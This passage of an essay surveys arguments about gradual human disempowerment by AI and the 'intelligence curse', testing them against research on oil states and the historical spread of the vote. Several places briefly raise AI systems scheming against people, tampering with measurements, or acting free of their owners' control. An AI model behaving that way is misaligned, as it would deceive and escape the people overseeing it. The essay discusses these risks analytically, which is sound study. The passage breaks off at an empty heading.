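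A stronger objection is that good advice to one person doesn't change what everybody else does. An honest adviser would have told the owner of Hammer Co., correctly, that the town was heading for trouble and that she would go bankrupt if she alone refused to automate. Governments have had detailed scientific advice on climate change for decades, and many people think they have done much less than the advice called for. AI advisers may also be restricted in what they can recommend. If a country needs to rebuild its political system, a commercial AI product may decline to help with the details.

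The objection is strong where one actor can respond to a warning without others' cooperation, as when a board replaces its chief executive or a government regulates its own agencies. It is much weaker against harms that arise only when thousands of firms or a dozen countries make the same sensible choice. In those cases, honest advisers would help mainly if they made agreements easier to reach and enforce. Christiano and Critch came closest to agreeing on this point.

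### Would the public notice?

Other critics expect harm from AI to provoke a response, because societies often ignore a hypothetical danger but react forcefully once it hurts them. Few people took airport security seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and afterwards the US government arguably went too far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary on the paper, likewise raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they emerge.

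The conference paper concedes that people may notice, but argues that the pressures on each system spill over into the others, as they did in the factory town, so people have fewer means of responding as the problem grows. Organised crime can take over a city in the same way. The gang intimidates witnesses and bribes a few police officers, and each success makes the next investigation harder. Residents know what is happening, but the police lose any chance of winning long before the gang controls everything.

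People can also lose influence while feeling that they are gaining it. A person who types one sentence and gets back a finished report feels more capable than before, although the AI system made nearly all the choices in the report. thezvi quotes the researcher davidad's estimate that humans could irrecoverably lose control within one to five years, while extinction would be ten to twenty years away because robots are harder to build than software. If there is such a gap, the years after people lose control might be some of the most comfortable they have known.

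The comparison with 11 September therefore gives limited comfort. The attacks made that danger obvious in a single morning, and nobody had been benefiting from it. Rising unemployment would be a clearer warning than cheap hammers, and the critics may well be right that voters would react to it, but whether they reacted early enough would depend on how long the good years lasted.

### Nobody in charge, or a few people

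Other critics accept that ordinary people could lose their influence but expect other people to gain it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that the scenarios in the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Like Christiano in his exchange with Critch, critics of this kind start from ownership, arguing that if AI ran the companies, the profits should still go to the shareholders. One critic also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built monuments to machines.

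This critic could not see how humans would be completely disempowered if AI systems were honest enough not to lie outrageously or tamper with measurements, nobody gave them strong property rights before they were thoroughly aligned, and there was no world war. He didn't take the first condition for granted, because he put the chance that AI able to replace people would scheme against them at perhaps 20%.

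One of the paper's authors replied that none of the three conditions had to break down fully. Businesses do much of their harm without lying, by ruthlessly pursuing a goal. AI systems could end up making the decisions even if they never receive legal rights, because firms would compete to let them. The author expected the condition about rights to weaken first.

thezvi goes further and thinks the paper should state a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act without any owner directing them. In his view the owner who keeps a hand on the controls loses to the one who tells the system to go and make money and leaves it alone. He also expects some people to set AI systems free on purpose.

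The critics have the stronger case about owners, because Critch left out how owners would lose their money and neither the paper nor thezvi explains it in detail. Both do give a reason to doubt that power would stay with a small group. Several such groups in competing countries would face the same pressure to hand decisions to AI as Hammer Co. did. Concentrated power could therefore be a stage on the way to nobody being in charge, though that stage would already be bad enough for someone with no shares and no vote that counts.

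*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing control to AI is bad at all. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might run things better and even give them more effective control over their circumstances. Relative disempowerment could then be a good bargain, but it is only safe if people can reverse it, and the process the paper describes removes their means of doing so. thezvi doesn't rule out a good future that humans don't control, but he thinks the chances are worst when people lose control unintentionally.

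### The missing fights

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech researcher Jedlička argues that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies behave under strain. He closely examines two of them, the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors and a 2025 account by Kasirzadeh.

Kasirzadeh separates decisive AI risks, in which one abrupt event causes a catastrophe, from accumulative ones. In accumulative risks, many smaller harms from AI weaken political and economic systems until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse. As Jedlička summarises it, her "Perfect Storm MISTER" scenario combines manipulation, insecurity (digital and biological), surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. Her scenario ends in an irreversible collapse, while the gradual decline that Kulveit and his co-authors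 describe could leave institutions running smoothly but serving somebody or something other than the public.

Jedlička's main objection to both is that every feedback in them makes matters worse, whereas in real societies some feedbacks counteract the harm. People interpret what is happening to them, find others who see it the same way, and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. AI has already provoked hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and a 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on its use. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may organise better than farm labourers did. In the paper, by contrast, AI-equipped security forces keep a possible revolution in check, and at the extreme people resemble "cattle in an industrial farm".

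He expects societies to split. People whose income depends on AI companies could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by those who have lost work or independence. Attachment to AI companions could also divide people. He cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and sought comfort from them when their mothers left the room. Some people who grow up with such companions may defend them, while others may come to resent being looked after. Countries would also diverge. The European Union might soften job losses, and China's Communist Party might keep tighter control over deployment. These differences make a single, worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

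From this he derives the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity would be a sudden break caused by AI itself, while a social one is a break in the life of a society caused by people expecting such AI and acting as though it were already on its way. The social break could come first, and it could prevent the AI from ever arriving.

Jedlička is right that the paper says little about unions, parties or riots. He overstates the case when he describes all of its feedbacks as reinforcing, because Kulveit and colleagues consider people using the state and public attitudes to defend their economic power. They argue that companies' growing influence would wear this defence down. Jedlička's historical evidence is also mixed, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and allows that a government that crushes a revolt may end up more secure than before.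 He doesn't predict which side would win, and he accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out.

Conflict therefore makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome much more likely. The timing of the conflict matters most. The screenwriters could hold up productions in 2023 because studios still needed people to write scripts. Hammer Co.'s workers could have held up hammer production in the year before the robots arrived, but they would have had to strike while they still had jobs and good wages.

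## The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that once AI can do most work, governments and companies will lose their main reason to invest in ordinary people. The series begins with a less visible kind of replacement than Hammer Co.'s. An office firm can stop hiring beginners, so the change could go on for years before anyone loses a job. Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, an AI company. Rudolf Laine, under the name L Rudolf L, wrote the earlier scenario that Scott Alexander mentions.

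### Pyramid replacement

A large white-collar firm is shaped like a pyramid, with many junior staff and a few senior people. People leave or move up every year, so the firm hires graduates, gives them its simplest tasks and trains them.

Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that works 20% faster than any of her junior analysts and does the job 10% better. It costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than an analyst. Laptops made analysts more productive in the 2000s, but firms still needed the analysts because a laptop couldn't take a task in plain English and do it, as the new system can.

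A manager could ignore the AI system, but a competitor would use it. She could fire all the analysts, but the system still has glitches and mass layoffs look bad. The easiest choice is to hire fewer graduates next year. If a firm has 100 beginners, promotes or loses 20 a year, and stops hiring new ones, it could empty its lowest level in five years without dismissing anyone.

Drago and Laine expect the process to move up the firm as AI improves:

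1. The firm hires fewer entry-level staff.
2. It stops hiring at entry level, and hiring one level up starts to shrink.
3. AI now works better when junior staff don't interrupt it. A recession or a bad quarter gives the firm a reason to announce layoffs, and the lowest level disappears. Most managers supervise more AI systems than people.
4. AI can do nearly every job in the firm. Shareholders see rivals cutting staff and demand the same.
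5. Only the top executives remain, directing a large number of AI systems.
6. In a few firms, the board decides that the executives are slowing things down and replaces them too.

They call the last step their most speculative prediction, and hope that taste, local knowledge and long-range planning will keep human chief executives useful. Regulation, unions, sceptical managers and weak competition could slow the process. They expect software firms to change early, and firms that sell prestige or personal relationships to change later, at least at senior levels.

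Surveys from 2026 show little sign that firms have moved far up this pyramid. Most executives had not yet seen any effect on jobs, and the cuts they expected were small enough that firms could make them by leaving vacancies unfilled.

The early steps might provoke little resistance because the first people to lose out are graduates who never got an offer. They have no employer to strike against, and they can't tell whether they lost the job to software or to another candidate. The staff who could strike are becoming more productive and may be earning more.

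### Why AI that obeys does not help

Drago and Laine use "powerful actors" to mean states, corporations and other organisations with enough resources to shape people's lives. These actors care about ordinary people for two reasons. First, people bring in money, as taxpayers or as workers who generate profit. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have done their engineers' laundry because the engineers were valuable and could leave. Second, people affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt.

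The intelligence curse is the claim that when powerful actors adopt AI that can replace people, they "lose their incentives to invest in people", starting with the financial incentive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the same point about taxes.

The intelligence curse doesn't require AI to misbehave. Suppose a finance minister asks an honest AI adviser whether a hundred new schools or a new power station for data centres would raise more revenue. The adviser correctly answers that the power station would, so the schools don't get built. An adviser with strong views about children might object, but Drago expects powerful customers to prefer systems that don't overrule them. Making AI follow its operator's instructions therefore doesn't prevent the curse, and replacing officials with such AI removes people who might have objected.

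The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people worse than countries with varied economies, though the record of oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be worse because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people as soldiers and officials, and AI could do those jobs.

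One early reader objected that oil keeps its value even if its owner does nothing, whereas an AI company must keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals. This difference makes idle, comfortable owners less likely, but a company under competitive pressure would have no more reason than an idle owner to pay for anyone's schooling.

If AI companies' share of a country's government revenue rose towards the share that oil provides in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun. In 2022, corporate taxes as a whole provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

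### A schooling budget

Suppose a state collects 100 a year, 90 of it from taxes on wages. If spending 10 on schooling raises wage revenue by 15%, or 13.5, the state gains 3.5, so even a ruler who doesn't care about children would pay for schools.

Now suppose AI companies take over much of the work. The state still collects 100, but only 20 comes from wages. The schools cost 10 and still raise wage revenue by 15%, but that is now only 3, so the state loses 7 by paying for them.

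The state breaks even on schooling when wage revenue is about 67, because 15% of 67 is 10. Schooling stops paying for itself once about a third of the state's revenue no longer comes from wages, long before work disappears.

Such a state might keep some schools open. If the first 0.5 of the budget teaches children to read and count, and this alone raises wage revenue by 4%, that spending still brings in 0.8 and is worth keeping. The state would cut the other 95% of the budget.

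Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine agree, but parents without wages can't pay a teacher, and the state would have no financial reason to pay one for them.

The example's result depends heavily on holding total revenue at 100. If AI made the economy so productive that the state collected 1,000, and wages still brought in 90, schooling would return 13.5 as before. A fall in wages' share of revenue is therefore not enough to produce the curse. Either wages themselves must fall, or the state must have a better use for its money. If 10 spent on data centres returned 30, a minister who could afford only one of the two would choose data centres. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence level at about one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. Those are guesses, but they show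 that even someone worried about wages doesn't consider an early collapse the most likely outcome.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the optimistic case that growth from AI will raise government revenue without higher tax rates, and that the money can pay for public goods, which produce more growth. This argument shows that a state could afford schools, which Drago and Laine don't deny. The link between public goods and growth also weakens part of their argument. They list infrastructure and stable government among the investments that would stop paying off, but AI companies need roads, electricity and courts that enforce contracts. Schools and clinics would be much more likely to lose funding.

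Collecting the money may be harder than the example assumes. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a tax on robots works because robots stay where they are, but it misses most of the lasting profit, which comes from intellectual property that a parent company can book in another country. A levy on AI revenue collects 3.7% of output in the simulation. Without something like it, a state could end up with little more than its 20 from wages. Schooling would still return only 3, and the state could no longer afford it.

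### Adding elections

A government that faces voters must weigh re-election as well as revenue. As a crude example, suppose staying in office is worth 40 to it, in the same units, and cutting schools would lower its chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. The cut would save 7 but lose an expected 8, so the government keeps the schools open.

Elections can therefore fully restore the incentive, but only if the electoral risk is large enough, which in this case means at least 17.5 points. When wages brought in 90, the government would have funded schools even if no voter had noticed. Now funding depends on voters noticing a cut, caring more about schools than about other issues, and having another party to vote for that would keep schools open. If both parties plan the same cut, the risk falls to almost nothing.

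Competition between countries increases the electoral risk needed to deter a government from cutting school funding. If the taxes that pay for schools drive away AI companies worth another 5 in revenue, the government gains 12 by cutting, and the electoral risk must reach 30 points to deter it. Drago and Laine expect this problem with a basic income, because a country that taxes its AI companies to fund one could fall behind others.

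Voters might also stop asking for schools if a degree no longer leads to a job, because many would rather have the money. They may be right, but their children would then grow up with fewer skills that anyone needs. Payments that depend on goodwill can also be withdrawn. In 2021 the United States enlarged its child tax credit and child poverty fell sharply, but Congress let the increase lapse at the end of the year, even though the parents could vote.

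### One to five years

In an earlier post, Drago predicted that the curse would begin once AI that was better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity was widely available. He expected the outcome to be locked in one to five years after that, and put the chance of such AI arriving within twenty years at over 90%. The later essays don't repeat the one-to-five-year figure. They describe a gradually accelerating change, slower than the one in *AI 2027*, in which a shortage of capable robots holds back the physical economy, and name Laine's scenario to 2040 as roughly their median.

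Five years looks short given the current rate of adoption. At the past year's pace, the share of American firms that use AI at all would rise from about a quarter to about two thirds in five years, and most firms that use AI for something are still far from running without staff. Much better systems would probably spread faster, but Drago gives no detailed reason why the outcome should be fixed so soon after they appear, and in a slow transition it may not be.

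Schooling is an exception because it pays off late. A child who starts school in 2027 will work from the mid-2040s until about 2090. If a finance ministry expects wages to bring in only 20 by then, it has no financial reason to educate her today, even though her parents' wages still bring in 90. Diffusion over twenty years protects her parents' jobs but not the return on her education. Finance ministries rarely plan that far ahead, so they may fund her schooling anyway.

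Slow diffusion gives people more elections, since a five-year transition includes one or two American presidential elections and a twenty-year transition includes five. Drago and Laine want people to have this time, and warn that the damage would be worse if a society noticed automation and went through it within a single election cycle. In a footnote they consider the opposite danger, that people might get used to each small loss and never react, but dismiss it because they expect AI to progress quickly. That reason is much weaker if firms adopt AI slowly. People could get used to firms no longer hiring beginners, for example.

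### Avert, diffuse, democratise

"The Intelligence Curse" proposes averting AI catastrophes, diffusing AI to individuals, and democratising institutions. These measures differ in how well they would work if people started late.

Drago and Laine propose averting catastrophes by screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new diseases, using AI to rewrite insecure software, and building defences that hold even if an AI system turns against its operators. They favour government projects modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. They want to avert catastrophes partly because frightened governments would probably respond by putting AI under central control, which Drago and Laine think is the most likely way to trigger the curse. For the same reason, they oppose a single national AI project as a way to prevent disasters.

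A government could do most of this after ordinary people had lost their leverage, because rulers fear pandemics too. But it could then choose mass surveillance over cleaner air, since surveillance would also protect it from the public. Acting that late might keep people alive but leave them without political power.

Diffusion begins with tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. Drago and Laine also want cheap open models, small businesses that control their own data, and AI that people can adapt to their own knowledge. The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse* summarises Drago's later advice, which also favours open-source AI and products that leave users in control of their data. His company has a commercial interest in this remedy, though he had argued for it on other grounds.

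In the long run, each person would have AI agents that earn income for them, and the state would tax the person. In the schooling example, this could bring revenue from individuals back to 90, but it wouldn't necessarily restore the state's reason to educate them. If an agent earned the same whoever owned it, schooling would add nothing to revenue, instead of 15%. Drago and Laine answer that the agents would depend on their owners' judgement and local knowledge. The remedy therefore works only if these stay valuable.

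People can't easily start on diffusion late, because it relies on them building up skills, data and property while their work still earns something. A company would gladly pay $20,000 a year for a system that replaces a skilled worker, but most of the people it replaces couldn't afford it. Laine's argument that early owners of capital will keep a permanent advantage also suggests that starting late would be hard. Open models are the part of diffusion most likely to last, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, though an old model may earn little against a new one. Drago and Laine admit that richer buyers could always afford stronger AI, and say they know of no general argument for how much the extra intelligence would be worth.

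Drago and Laine's proposals for democratising are campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that show voters who lobbied for a bill. They also suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays part of the returns directly to citizens, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

These measures are the hardest to pass late, because they would restrain the people who must pass them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must tax AI use before they lose every incentive to look after their citizens. According to *AI에 휩쓸려 구시대로 회귀?*, a column in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, the American senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-off 50% tax on AI companies' shares, paid in shares to a public fund. Two other American politicians, Elizabeth Warren and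 Greg Casar, want to tax AI and spend the money on health insurance and retraining for people who lose their jobs to it. The column points out that American firms now pay payroll tax on an employee but not on software doing the same job.

A public fund would probably outlast a benefit that politicians renew every year, since abolishing the fund means taking something people already own. But Drago and Laine doubt that even good institutions would last without economic support, which is why they put so much weight on diffusion.

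### Can people vote their way out?

Drago made this reply himself in his earlier post, writing that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out, but that governments weren't ready. The joint essays go further and treat democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse.

Some of his readers thought this got the order wrong. They went further than Kulveit, arguing that democracy would not last once states stopped needing large numbers of workers and soldiers. One suggested that the powerful could abandon one group at a time while promising the others they would be safe. Pyramid replacement would make this easier because graduates would lose out first and managers later. For years most voters would still have jobs, and many might resent paying for those who didn't.

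The readers' argument is too strong as it stands. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work or fight, because they vote. But pensioners vote in a system that still needs their children's work, so they don't show what would happen if hardly anyone were needed. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns of a similar risk, that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions unless societies reinforce their local foundations. Voters could prevent the curse if they used their votes early to pass laws that are hard to reverse.

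### Tacit knowledge

The other main reply is that firms will keep needing people because much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. For example, a nurse notices that a patient who says he is fine looks worse than yesterday, and a site manager knows which supplier always delivers late. Drago and Laine also rely on this reply, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that such local knowledge makes central planning inefficient. Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) also covers tacit knowledge as a barrier to automation.

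They expected the barrier to last at least a few years. Using METR's trend from early 2025, they estimated that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, and almost nine before it could do the same for year-long tasks. Those figures assume that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, as on METR's later plot, the same progress would take about four and five years respectively. But tacit knowledge should matter most in tasks that call for judgement, where METR still finds models weaker.

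The barrier could be useful even if it protected only some people. Drago and Laine argue that even if only a small fraction of people remained economically relevant, states and companies would have a reason to find and train them. But a state that needed one person in fifty could pay for only a few selective schools.

Pyramid replacement also reduces the supply of tacit knowledge, because people acquire much of it in the entry-level jobs that disappear first. Every firm would like experienced staff later, but training beginners is expensive, and a rival can hire them away once they are skilled. If most firms stop hiring graduates in 2030, few people will have fifteen years' experience in 2045.

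## Oil states and the spread of the vote as historical tests

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse share the historical claim that rulers look after people when they need them and neglect them otherwise. Oil states are one test, because oil can free a government from needing its citizens' money. The spread of the vote is another, because rulers who held all the power agreed to share it.

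### Does oil make states less democratic?

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources, such as oil, that do not depend on its citizens' work. Scholars of the Middle East had long argued that oil let governments there ignore demands for democracy. But almost every oil-rich government in the region had always been authoritarian, so researchers couldn't tell from the region alone whether oil was the cause. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997.

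He used a scale from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and measured reliance on oil as the value of fuel exports divided by gross domestic product. He then estimated how well oil exports predicted a country's score five years later, after allowing for its earlier score, average income, exports of other minerals, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was an advanced industrial country. Each extra ten percentage points of oil reliance was associated with a score about a third of a point lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola, where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, the difference is 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a slightly larger effect. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them rather than to the state.

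The same amount of oil did more harm in poor countries. Ross calculated the effect of $10 billion a year in new oil exports on a country of twenty million people that had previously exported none. The country would lose about 0.93 points within five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

A footnote in the article reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. This weakens the result because countries differ in lasting ways that no data set records. If a country had weak courts and a powerful royal family long before anyone drilled there, a researcher comparing it with Denmark could mistake the royal family's effect for oil's.

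In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to plot the history of 53 countries that relied on natural resources and see whether each became less democratic as its resource income rose. Only eight did. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. In a fixed-effects model of 163 countries, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

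In reply, Andersen and Ross (2014) objected in *The Big Oil Change* that Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries without comparing them with countries that had no resource wealth. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries democratized further and faster.

Andersen and Ross also thought that looking at 200 years of data together hid a change. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, these seizures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did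 so at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of the largest producers.

Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's model but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They found that oil did hold democracy back in the later period, even with fixed effects. The size of the effect is much less certain. In their preferred version, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 a person) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. They admit that they can't prove governments' takeover of the oil industry caused the change.

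In his review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross made a narrower claim than he had in 2001. He found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, but did not extend this finding to other minerals. Andersen and Ross add that oil has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. This is probably the most important finding in this debate for the argument about AI, because it means that although oil seems to help dictators stay in power, there is little sign that it regularly turns democracies into dictatorships.

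### What rulers do with the money

The best known of the explanations Ross tested concerns taxes. A government with oil can tax its people lightly, and people who pay little tax may be less inclined to ask what the government does with the money. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and purchases were more democratic. Once Ross accounted for this, the effect of oil shrank by 17%, so light taxation may explain some of it. But the effect of taxes faded within two or three years, which doesn't fit a theory about slow changes in how citizens see the state. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East caused revolts but did not produce demands for democracy.

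Oil also pays for patronage, the jobs, subsidies and contracts that a government gives out in return for loyalty. Governments that spent more were less democratic, but spending accounted for only about 7% of oil's effect on democracy. A government can also use oil money to keep unions, business groups and charities dependent on it, so that nobody outside the state can organise opposition. Ross had no direct data on such groups.

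The last use of the money is repression. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and countries with higher military spending were somewhat less democratic. However, oil exporters did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce. They may have bought better equipment or paid higher wages, but the figures can't show whether the extra spending was meant to control their own people.

Ross also considered an explanation that doesn't depend on rulers' intentions. When an economy grows through factories and offices, more people gain bargaining power because they learn specialised skills and get used to making decisions at work. Oil can make a country rich without this change. Countries where more men worked in industry and services were more democratic, as the theory predicts, but Ross found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of such jobs. Of his explanations, this one is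 closest to the claim that AI will take away people's leverage, but it has the least support.

His results give less support to the prediction that states will stop paying for schools. He suggests that oil governments may subsidise education and health care generously while their citizens remain politically weak. If so, a state can educate its people even when it has little financial need for educated workers. Oil may reduce accountability much more reliably than it reduces spending on education and health care.

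### Norway, Botswana, Kuwait and Nigeria

Some resource-rich countries are stable democracies. If their institutions were already accountable before the revenue arrived, people in today's democracies have some reason for hope. The percentages below come from Ross's index and are mostly for 1995.

| Country | Resource exports as a share of GDP | Before the money | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
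| Norway | Oil, gas and coal, 13% | Ministers answered to parliament from 1884, and nearly all adults could vote from 1913. Oil production began in 1971. | Democracy without interruption |
| Botswana | Diamonds and other minerals, 35% | Chiefs consulted public assemblies. The first national election was in 1965, and large-scale diamond mining began in 1971. | Regular elections. The governing party lost power for the first time in 2024. |
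| Kuwait | Oil, 46% | The ruling family depended on merchants for revenue. Oil exports began in 1946. | An elected assembly with limited powers, which emirs have suspended several times, most recently in 2024 |
| Nigeria | Oil, 45% (1991) | A new parliament took over at independence in 1960, and a coup ended it in 1966. | Mostly military rule until 1999, and elected governments since |

Norway's voters already controlled the government when oil was found, so they decided what to do with it. Their parliament put most of the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and it lets the government spend only a small percentage of the fund each year. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes, so their government still has reason to care whether they work.

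Kuwait shows how oil can weaken people who once had leverage. Around 1910 the ruler raised taxes, and several leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain in protest. He needed their money, so he gave in to get them back. Once the ruling family had oil revenue, it no longer depended on the merchants. According to Jill Crystal's history of Kuwait and Qatar, which Ross cites, both governments became less accountable to merchants.

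Kuwaiti citizens have nevertheless lived well, with free schooling and health care and, for most of those in work, a government job. This is close to relative disempowerment. Foreigners, who make up about two thirds of residents, do most of the work in private firms. The economy depends on them far more than on many citizens, but the state treats them worse. It doesn't let them vote and can deport them if they cause trouble.

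Nigeria relied on oil about as much as Kuwait did, but it produces less oil and has more than 200 million people to share it with. Its governments could not have bought everyone's loyalty as Kuwait's did, so they bought the loyalty of fewer people. Nigeria's parliament collapsed before oil brought in much money, so oil can't explain why the army took power, though it may help explain why the army kept it for so long.

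These cases fit the idea that earlier institutions matter, but they don't prove it. Norway was also rich before it found oil, and relied on oil much less than Kuwait or Nigeria did. Botswana seems to be better evidence because it was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence. But if minerals other than oil don't help dictators survive, as Ross's later work suggests, then a democracy with diamonds isn't much of an exception. Menaldo argued in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that weak institutions come first, since governments that can't collect taxes have the strongest reason to turn to oil. If he is right, the poor record of oil states reflects weak governments more than oil.

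Latin America is harder to fit into a simple account. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Dunning argues that wealthy people in very unequal countries resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them, and that they have less to fear if oil pays for public services. Income from AI could have the same effect if the government receives enough of it.

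### War, revolt and the vote

The idea that taxation leads to representation comes largely from European history. From the 1970s on, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built modern states mainly to fight wars. War required soldiers, food and money, which people did not hand over willingly, so rulers had to send tax collectors and build courts and offices. They also had to bargain, accepting assemblies that could refuse taxes and giving towns and landowners rights they could defend in court. In England after 1689, kings could not raise taxes without Parliament, and their repeated wars with France gave Parliament a strong hold on them.

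States that needed mass armies later extended the bargain to people with little property. In 1918, after conscripting millions for the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men of 19 and 20 who had served, and to most women over 30.

Tilly did not think that war always led to rights. Where trade and cities were weak, as in Russia, rulers made deals with landlords, who forced peasants to provide the taxes and soldiers. Russia needed its peasants at least as much as England needed its merchants, but a merchant could hide his money or ship it abroad, while the law tied a serf to the land. Rights depended on people's ability to refuse, which AI could weaken well before it made their work useless. For example, a worker can't easily strike if her employer could replace her within a week, even if her work is still useful.

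In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ruling elites gave workers the vote to prevent revolt. Giving them money would have avoided a permanent loss of power, but they argue that workers wouldn't have believed the payments would continue. People can organise a revolt only at certain times, such as during a depression or after a lost war, and once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The vote solves this problem because it lets workers set taxes themselves, even when they can't threaten revolt.

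In a simplified example, workers normally receive 40 a year, and a successful revolt would give them 50 a year after the damage. In a year when revolt is possible, the elite can offer them as much as 70 to stay calm. If revolt is possible one year in ten, the workers can expect an average of 43 (70 in one year and 40 in the other nine). That is less than 50, so patient workers would revolt. To avoid losing everything, the elite offers them the vote, which lets them secure 55 every year.

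If revolt is instead possible every other year, the workers can expect an average of 55 without the vote, because the elite has to keep paying. So they don't revolt, and the elite keeps its power. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why imperial Germany, with its large and well-organised socialist movement, introduced social insurance early but did not become a full democracy until after the First World War. People won lasting rights when they had leverage that they expected to lose.

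There is some direct evidence for their account. When Earl Grey's government introduced the bill that became Britain's Reform Act of 1832, he said its purpose was to make revolution unnecessary. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) mapped the riots of 1830 and 1831 in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines, and found that constituencies close to riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. The riots did not stop the machines, as Jedlička points out, but they seem to have helped widen the vote. The act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, not to the labourers.

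This theory implies that people who expect AI to take away their leverage should ask for lasting power while they can still cause trouble. However, the basic model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back, and in the American South the elite did. Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, while federal troops were still in the region. After the troops stopped protecting them, white politicians used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to remove them from the rolls. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Southern landowners depended on Black workers throughout, but the workers couldn't turn this dependence into political power.

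### When the elite gains from more voters

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered an explanation in 2004 that doesn't depend on a threat. They argued that politicians with few voters win elections by handing out favours, while politicians with many voters have to provide things that benefit everyone. For example, a town council with £10,000 to spend could give each voter a favour worth £100 if only 100 men could vote. If 10,000 people could vote, each favour would be worth only £1, and a sewer worth £5 to each voter would be the better way to win.

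Many existing voters would also have preferred sewers to political favours, because nineteenth-century cities were growing fast and cholera killed rich people too. Those who received few favours had good reason to let more people vote, since politicians would then have more reason to spend on public services. Lizzeri and Persico point to the rise in British local spending on services such as water and sanitation after the reforms. This fits their argument, but growing towns would have needed more sewers anyway, and both the fear of revolt and voters' self-interest could have contributed to the reforms.

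On this account, wealthy people could still have some reason to share power after jobs are lost. They would still breathe the same air and catch the same diseases as everyone else, and they might still want a government that provides public goods instead of favours to insiders. If AI let them buy clean air, medicine and security privately, they would have less reason to want such a government.

### Where oil and AI differ

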